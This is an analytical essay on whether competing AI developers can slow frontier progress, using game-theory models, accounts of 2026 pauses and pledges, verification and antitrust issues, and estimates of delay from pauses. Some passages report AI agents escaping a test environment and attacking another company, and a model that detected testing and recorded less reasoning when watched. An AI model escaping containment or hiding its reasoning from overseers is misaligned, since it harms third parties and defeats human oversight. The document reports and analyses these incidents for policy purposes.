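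The boards of the four largest companies have more power over the total, and their shareholders have started to put pressure on them. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day in October, after reporting that its cloud revenue had doubled. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) names pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks as the holders of the debt. AI developers also depend on backers. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* relays a report that OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall that outside funders would have to cover.

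If credit stays expensive, 2027 could offer a fairly good test of how much AI progress depends on it. Developers that rent computing from heavily indebted companies should slow down relative to Google, which can still borrow cheaply and builds its own data centres. If they all slow equally, the cause is probably something else. Anthropic, for example, has already postponed training its next models by at least six weeks for safety reasons, so anyone who measures progress in early 2027 will have to separate the effects of that delay from those of expensive credit.

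## Testing whether competing developers can slow down

Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run is some evidence against the most familiar argument from momentum, which is that no company can slow down because its rivals would carry on. Amodei himself relied on that argument in January. A simple game can show that what rivals do depends on what they stand to gain, whereas the argument assumes they would keep going whatever the company did.

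### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell below, the first number is what the outcome is worth to A and the second is what it is worth to B. This version is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The payoffs are the same for B, so each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 1, although both would prefer to slow together and get 3. Promising to slow doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that the other will keep its own.

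Now suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. The result is an assurance game:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but it now prefers to slow if B slows. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing, so A should slow if *p* is above one half. Good evidence that B is slowing can therefore change A's decision, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would only make racing more tempting.

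The danger of racing can turn one game into the other. Suppose a company that races alone loses control of its AI with probability *q* and then gets nothing. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 once *q* is above 25%. If winning were worth 10, *q* would have to be above 70%. So people who agree about how rivals behave can still disagree about whether a joint slowdown would hold, because they differ on the value of winning or the risk of losing control.

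A law can also change the game by penalizing companies that race. If the penalty is 2 points, a company in the prisoner's dilemma gets 2 points for racing alone and −1 if both race, so slowing is better whatever the other company does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model with four factors: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these factors, both countries pause, both race, or both would like to pause but fear that the other won't. In another case, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, this case ends if the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not if its chip supply is cut.

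### More rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI is safe. Safety takes effort, so a team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

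Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up can just win by choosing *s* − *Δ*, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore accepts defeat only if:

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *Δ*, or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

So the leader can adopt full safety without being overtaken only if its lead is at least *e*. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as more teams join.

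If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*) or 1, whichever is smaller. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when *e* is 1, which means a team values a rival's safe success no more than a disaster.

| Teams | What they know | Risk if *μ* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 30% |
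| 5 | Nothing | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 83% | 54% |

A larger *μ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners, which lowers the risk. Adding teams raises the risk in every case. Knowledge also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can win by giving up a little safety, and the leader must then give up some safety to stay ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human participants, supports the idea that trailing teams take more risks, although its participants were not running AI companies.

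By this reasoning, OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures could make a race more dangerous, since rivals can use them to judge how capable its models are. But the race model doesn't include safety promises, and in an assurance game, information about whether rivals are keeping such promises is what lets both sides slow down.

The model also leaves out governments and has only one round. It gives every firm 0 after a disaster, which implies that a disaster hurts them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) spreads the race over many rounds. Taking precautions in a round is slower and more expensive than skipping them. The risk of disaster grows with the number of rounds in which the winner skipped them, so a company that has cut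 corners once can still reduce the danger by taking precautions in later rounds. This is closer to the choice AI companies faced in 2026.

### Promises and pauses from February to September

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models became more capable than it could keep safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had already made an allowance for competitors' behavior in 2025. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

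Anthropic's new policy replaced the promise with goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. As thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do. A company in an assurance game might well write such a policy, because it would slow down if the others did. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might also write one to look cooperative, since a promise that depends on everyone else is easy to make.

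Yet Anthropic was already holding a model back when it dropped the promise. It kept Mythos from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic gave up an advantage that a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would have kept. But a company can use a model in its own research while holding back its release, so the delay may have reduced Anthropic's sales without slowing its progress much.

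In July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the frontier, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies believe they are in an assurance game and want a way to reach the better outcome, but weaker evidence about what their employers would do if slowing down became expensive.

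The first large pauses came after an accident in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, slowed its wider development and stopped work on Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI held back its largest training run for a few weeks while it tightened security and ran more tests. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similar steps, including halting cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

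These pauses refute the claim that a company facing competition can never stop. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop as a precaution, because one whose agents are attacking other people's computers has its own reasons to shut them down. OpenAI also released Astra soon afterwards. According to Rodriguez, the outside testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

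In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Epoch AI's staff were testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year, so the halt delayed that line of models but did not end it.

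Some people think that companies should slow only releases. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI models to new drugs, which laboratories keep developing while regulators decide what reaches pharmacies. Slowing only releases would protect the public from untested products, but it would do little to stop AI systems inside a company from speeding up work on their successors, the danger that most worried Amodei.

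### The September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two would be very useful. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on progress, and that governments seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators, which it could do without other companies or governments.

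Altman agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. These replies came within two days and made coordination look possible, but they were easy to make, and a company that intended to race would have had good reason to say the same.

The governments were much less receptive. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins in AI wins. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The New Indian Express points out that such statements put the winner's advantage at its highest value, which leaves the least room for an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma payoff table, this means replacing the 4 with a larger number. The Chinese government was no more receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry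 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Beijing had some basis for this reading, because Amodei proposed slowing American companies while tightening controls on chips for China. If Chinese leaders think the purpose of a slowdown is to keep them behind, they have no reason to treat it as a first step towards a joint slowdown. Later in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Such a channel could build some trust, but it does not limit anyone's research.

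*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a different order, in which the United States pauses AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then tries hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This strategy would be sensible in an assurance game, where making a sacrifice first can convince the other side to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the time to catch up, so the risk depends on how long the pause lasts and how soon Americans could detect it.

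### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says no particular incident prompted the decision and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was unsatisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months.

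This is the best example so far of a precautionary delay. Anthropic acted without waiting for a rival to do the same, and it stopped training, not just a release. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company also moved dozens of capabilities engineers to safety, security and related teams and was transferring more than 100 others. However, smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay.

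Anthropic also began an experiment with a short delay. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate, but even a short wait tests whether a company can keep its newest model out of its capabilities research.

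Altman and Brockman published their statement on the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Society could relax these limits as people became more confident in safety methods. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested using perplexity along with other evaluations to set the thresholds, but named no number, date or enforcement body. They also complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies kept comparable standards. A faces the same problem in the assurance game when it doesn't know *p*.

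Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, 11 days after the company listed on the stock market and raised $81 billion. If investors could not tolerate any slowdown, the price should have fallen. But MSCI, which compiles share indexes, added the company to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy. Investors could also have known about the delay since October 26, when Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus and warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. The price rise therefore shows at most that investors can tolerate a six-week delay at a company that is growing quickly.

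### What did not slow

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and Google claims that the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the same month that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had held back a model of its own.

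Anthropic also kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before his second. By then it had paused the general release of newer frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Customers still got a steady supply of better systems from all the main companies throughout the autumn.

Releases are a poor measure of whether research has slowed, because companies usually finish training a model weeks or months before they release it. Most of the models released in the autumn probably came from work done before or during the summer. A slowdown that began in September might not be visible in releases until 2027.

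If competition sustains the pace, rivals should also have taken over the chips, researchers or customers that the slower companies gave up. No public evidence shows that Google or Meta did this in response to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google might have released the same four models on the same dates if nobody had paused. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept nearly all their chips and staff, so rivals had very little to take. A year-long pause by one company would be a much stronger test.

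The episode tests the internal mechanisms even less. If Anthropic's next model is as good as people expected, that might be because research has its own momentum, or because the smaller experiments continued and the large run was only six weeks late. The 14-day wait can't be used to measure how much AI speeds up research either, since researchers can still use the previous model. To learn more, Anthropic would have to give the new model to some teams and withhold it from similar ones.

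January should provide better evidence about competition. If Anthropic extends its delay while OpenAI and Google begin new pretraining runs, the disadvantage of acting alone will grow, and observers can see how long Anthropic accepts it. If a rival responds by postponing a run of its own, that would be the first sign that one company's restraint makes another's more likely.

### How outsiders could check a pause

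Outsiders currently have little evidence for judging Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The prospectus said that the company had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That makes it good evidence that Anthropic moved the date, but it doesn't show whether the company had the chips and data to start in November.

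The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Someone would have to log every job that used the new model and decide whether it counted as safety research. Many methods serve both safety and capabilities research. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable.

The speed of detection affects whether a promise can hold. Suppose two companies in the prisoner's dilemma choose again every month, and each slows until it catches the other racing, then races for good. A company that cheats gains 1 point a month until its rival notices, and loses 2 points a month afterwards. Let *δ* be how much it values next month's payoff relative to this month's, and *k* the number of months before the rival notices. Cheating does not pay if:

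*δ*^*k* ≥ 1/3

*δ* has to be at least 0.33 if the rival notices cheating after one month, and at least 0.83 if it takes six months. Even companies whose payoffs favour racing can therefore keep an agreement if they detect cheating quickly and expect to compete for a long time. But no inspection system can make this kind of agreement work for a company that thinks the next model will settle the race, because that company cares little about later rounds and would need to face a penalty before it wins.

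Arms control offers a partial guide. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but still allowed underground tests, which they could not detect. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, however, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering customers' questions. An agreement on AI would probably have to limit something inspectors can count, such as chips, or let inspectors into data centres.

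Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to work inside AI companies, and he has compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. They could confirm when a training run started, or check which teams used a model. thezvi credits OpenAI and Anthropic with admitting evaluators but says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators also need to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

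Even with full access, the parties would have to agree on what to measure. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. He is right that no single score captures it, but this is a bigger problem for a limit on capability than for a fixed waiting period or a delayed training run, which evaluators could check with dates and computer logs.

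### Competition law

Even companies that trusted each other could break American competition law by agreeing to slow down. The main statute, the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing statute on joint research gives these agreements only partial protection, so the firm recommends involving the government and possibly seeking a new exemption from Congress. Companies could also face claims under other laws, including that their directors had failed in their duties to shareholders.

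A company that delays its own training run without consulting anyone has not made an agreement, so Anthropic's decision carries much less risk under the Sherman Act than an agreement with a rival would. The law mainly obstructs the direct promises that would help two companies in an assurance game reach the better outcome. Companies can still make public statements and hope that rivals respond. The statements of November 30 may have prompted such a response, although two essays on the same day are not evidence of a deal.

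Critics think the legal obstacle is there for a good reason. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel of established companies, because small rivals could not afford the required tests. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce the limits. These objections have some merit, since companies that agreed to spend less on new models could raise their profits whether or not anyone became safer. But the objections are about who should set the limits and who would benefit, and they don't show that limits would fail to slow progress.

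Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law need no agreement with each other. It would also penalise racing, which changes the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. In his second essay, Amodei calls for the government to be able to block both releases and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Six weeks earlier, Politico had reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. With a threshold that high, the bill might have stopped a model after something had gone badly wrong, but it would not have required any company to slow down beforehand.

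## Estimating how much delay a pause would cause

People who say AI progress is hard to stop rarely say how much delay a given amount of restraint would cause. A simple measure is the number of months of delay per month of restraint, where delay means how much later AI systems reach some level of capability than they would have without the restraint. If a year-long pause makes that level arrive a year late, the ratio is 1. If momentum is strong, the ratio would be near 0, because rivals would do the work instead or developers would soon make up the lost time. The ratio can exceed 1, for example if researchers leave the field during a pause and don't return.

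An estimate has to specify whose progress it covers and which level of capability. The same pause can delay one company by six weeks and the frontier by almost nothing, and it can delay the next model more than it delays later ones.

### One company's six weeks

Anthropic's postponement of a training run is a convenient case because its length, six weeks, is known. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 to 16 points a year. If Anthropic improves at that pace and makes no progress during the six weeks, it loses 14 × 6/52 to 16 × 6/52 points, or about 1.6 to 1.8. That is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on the index.

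The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued running smaller experiments. If those experiments account for half of the company's progress, the loss is 0.8 to 0.9 points, or three weeks.

The frontier as a whole is delayed less, because a different company has taken the lead about every seven weeks. Suppose that Anthropic and one rival take turns releasing the best model, seven weeks apart, and each release raises the best score by 2 points. If every Anthropic release comes six weeks late, then for six weeks out of every 14 the best score is 2 points lower than it would have been. The average shortfall is about 0.9 points, or three weeks of progress. With three companies taking turns, the average delay is two weeks.

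A longer pause would add little further delay. Once Anthropic is more than seven weeks late, its rival's next model comes out first and the frontier depends on the rival alone. In the two-company example, the frontier is then three and a half weeks behind on average, whether Anthropic pauses for eight weeks or a year. A year-long pause therefore delays the frontier by less than a tenth of a month for each month of pausing.

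This calculation assumes that the rival doesn't change its pace in response and learns nothing from Anthropic's models. If the rival also waited six weeks, the frontier would be delayed by six weeks.

### A worldwide freeze on training compute

Suppose instead that every developer in the world had to stop increasing the compute it uses for training, but could keep its chips and carry on with research. Assume that training compute has been growing 5 times a year and that better algorithms have been adding a factor of 3, so effective compute has been growing 15 times a year. Assume also that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. The share of progress that comes from algorithms is then:

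ln 3 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.10 / 2.71 = 41%

If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 41% of its old pace. After a one-year pause, the frontier would be about seven months behind where it would otherwise have been, a ratio of delay to pause length of 0.59.

That is too optimistic about algorithms if their gains also depend on growing compute. Gundlach's team attributed 88% of past gains to innovations whose advantage grows with scale. If those gains stopped too, only 12% of algorithmic progress would be left, and the pace would fall to 0.12 × 1.10/2.71, or about 5%. A one-year freeze would then delay progress by more than 11 months.

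An intermediate case is a freeze that also covers the chips used for experiments. Suppose experimental compute is the only input to research and has also grown fivefold a year. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, the returns to research, *r*, are ln 3/ln 5, or 0.68. When an input grows this fast, all past research equals only seven and a half months of work at the current rate. One more year at a constant rate makes the total 2.6 times as large, so efficiency improves by a factor of 2.6^0.68, or 1.9, instead of 3. Progress runs at 24% of its old pace in the first year, 12% in the second and 8% in the third.

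| Algorithms during the freeze | Pace in the first year | Delay from a one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Improve 9 times a year, with help from AI researchers | 81% | 2.3 months |
| Keep improving 3 times a year | 41% | 7.1 months |
| Slow down because experimental compute stops growing | 24% | 9.1 months |
| Lose 88% of their gains | 5% | 11.4 months |

The actual pace could fall outside the range from 5% to 41%. AI systems that doubled the rate of algorithmic progress would offset much of the freeze, as the table's first row shows. Algorithms would have to improve 15-fold a year to offset it completely. Post-training could also keep the pace above 41%, because the 88% figure describes pretraining up to 2023 and a limit on training runs would not stop developers from spending more compute on longer reasoning.

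The measured rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, algorithms would supply 72% of the growth in effective compute. But figures that high resemble the catch-up rates described earlier, so they probably overstate how fast the frontier would move under a freeze.

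The pace could also fall below 5%. In the calculation with frozen experiments, progress keeps slowing for as long as the freeze lasts, so it would eventually drop below that level. Investors might also lose interest in a field whose models had stopped getting larger.

### Forecasts of slower compute growth

A complete freeze is an extreme case. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine a milder one, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to the growth equation for research, with experimental compute as the only input. Once algorithmic progress has settled at a steady rate, the result is:

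growth of time horizon = *η* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

Here *η* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. More compute lengthens the horizon by letting developers train larger models (the 1 in the brackets) and run more of the experiments that improve algorithms (the *r*). If *η* and *r* are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

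To check whether *η* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are built with nearly the same methods. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single value of *η*, about 0.45, fitted all 30 data points fairly well, which means ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

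They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, as reported by The Information, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. This moves the projected date when AI completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

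Those dates are already outdated. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of one working week, and if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from there, AI will reach one-month tasks in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The faster growth also weakens the derivation, which assumes that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If horizons started growing faster and compute didn't, the two are not strictly proportional.

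The estimated effect of slower compute growth may be more reliable than the dates. Adding human researchers to the model changes this effect only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute had been growing fivefold a year and then stopped growing completely, horizons would grow at about 12% of their old pace in the long run under the same formula, entirely because of the growing staff.

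The main weakness of Whitfill and colleagues' analysis is how it treats research done by AI. They acknowledge that making experimental compute the bottleneck rules out a self-sustaining software loop from the start. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), instead predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. It also expected AI to automate a substantial amount of research once horizons reached tens of hours, which is roughly where they are now.

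### What happens when a pause ends

The calculations so far concern progress during a restriction. Once the restriction ends, developers may progress faster than before, because chips or ideas accumulated while they waited. This catch-up effect, often called overhang, would reduce the lasting delay. It could also be dangerous in itself, since society would have less time to adapt to each new level of capability.

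In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how large the effect could be. The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research. These inputs are judgements and illustrative assumptions, several of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

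If all developers stop research for a year at the start of the scenario while their stock of chips keeps growing, the next advance comes 12 months late. When they resume, they have four times as much compute as when they stopped, so they complete each later stage faster than they would have without the pause. They reach the end of the scenario only 5.2 months late.

In general, let *P* be the length of the pause in months and *T* the time the developers would have needed to reach the goal. The speed of research grows at a monthly rate *g* because of the extra compute, and here it doubles every 12 months, so *g* is ln 2/12. The lasting delay is:

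delay = (1/*g*) × ln[1 + (*e*^(*gP*) − 1) × *e*^(−*gT*)]

| Length of pause | Delay to a goal 18 months away | Delay to a goal 36 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 5.5 months |

A pause delays distant goals less because developers have longer to benefit from the extra chips. Two people can therefore give very different figures for the same pause without disagreeing, if one means the delay to the next model and the other means the delay to an AI several years away. A later pause causes more delay because it leaves developers less time to benefit from the chips. If the year-long pause began ten months into the 18-month scenario, it would delay the end by about 8.5 months.

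The result depends on the assumption that chips keep arriving at the same rate. If the stock of chips stopped growing during the pause, developers would resume where they left off and reach every goal a full year late. Gan fixes the growth of compute in advance, so the model cannot show how a pause would affect orders for chips.

It is also not obvious that fast catch-up makes AI more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, an early pause slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe even if safety researchers learn nothing from it, because developers spend less time with the dangerous models near the end. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because developers spend the pause with a more dangerous model. These results assume that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how quickly it comes, an assumption that people who worry about overhang generally reject.

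### The search for precedents

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched for the catch-up effect in history. It looked through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of technological progress. It found no good example, meaning a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because an important input had improved in the meantime.

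The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause followed.

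Graphs of progress in optical cables and particle accelerators look more like the expected pattern, but the pauses had internal causes. Existing designs had reached their limits, and progress resumed when engineers found better ones.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans, and they tend to leave stricter rules in place when they lift one. Investors move their money elsewhere, and researchers change careers. The paused industry's inputs may also stop improving if it was an important customer. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engines improved without them. But AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a pause in AI might slow progress in chips too.

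These reasons apply much better to a five-year ban than to a pause of a few months. A six-week delay doesn't make researchers change careers or manufacturers cancel factories. A pause on training also lets developers keep serving customers, whose payments would continue to fund chips. The search is useful evidence that catch-up isn't automatic, but it included few cases where an outside restriction ended completely while the key input kept improving. Where those conditions hold for AI, the growth in chips is a good reason to expect at least some catch-up.

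### Pauses on training, research and chips

How much a pause delays progress depends on what developers may still do while it lasts.

| What stops | What continues | Delay while it lasts | Likely catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Experiments, post-training, chip production | Up to one month per month for the next large model | Strong, from both chips and ideas |
| All research on capabilities | Chip production, service to customers | About one month per month | Moderate to strong, from chips |
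| Chip production | Training and research on existing chips | Little at first, then growing | Weak, mostly from ideas |

A pause on large training runs is the easiest kind for developers to work around, because they can use the time to test methods on small models, improve the models they already have and plan the next run. In Barnett's list of 36 pretraining innovations, a quarter took almost no computation to develop, although some of them needed many chips to test. His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so researchers used more compute than he counted, but they could probably have managed with less than they used. If the growth he found continues to 2028, the median innovation that takes significant computation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap that low might slow algorithmic progress, but only if it covered research as well as the largest training runs.

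A permanent cap on training compute also gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will need about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. *The Closing Window* points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. It suggests that limits on compute would stop working altogether if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

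Stopping research as well would prevent most new methods from accumulating, but it would be much harder for outsiders to check. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks a government could deter most forbidden research within its own borders, as governments already do with chemical and biological weapons. He is much less confident that one country could verify a ban in another, and he worries about the surveillance it would take.

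If some developers don't comply, a pause can delay frontier progress only until one of them catches up. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it would take about four and a half years. He expects both periods to be longer in practice because algorithms would improve more slowly during a pause. If developers could make only 12% of the usual algorithmic gains without growing their compute, the one with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 18 years. Rivals close to the frontier would need far less time, and Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country's closest rival would catch up in about a year.

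Governments could also restrict research without stopping it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. In one of its examples, as Gan describes it, companies reserve 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. Developers in Gan's scenario normally use 50% for capabilities research, so this would be a tenfold cut. It would make research about 3.2 times slower at any given stage, but because total compute keeps growing, the 18-month scenario would take about 33 months rather than 57.

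Another option is to make developers do their research with older models. To delay progress by as much as a year in Gan's scenario, those models would have to be 21 months old. By that standard, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research causes very little delay.

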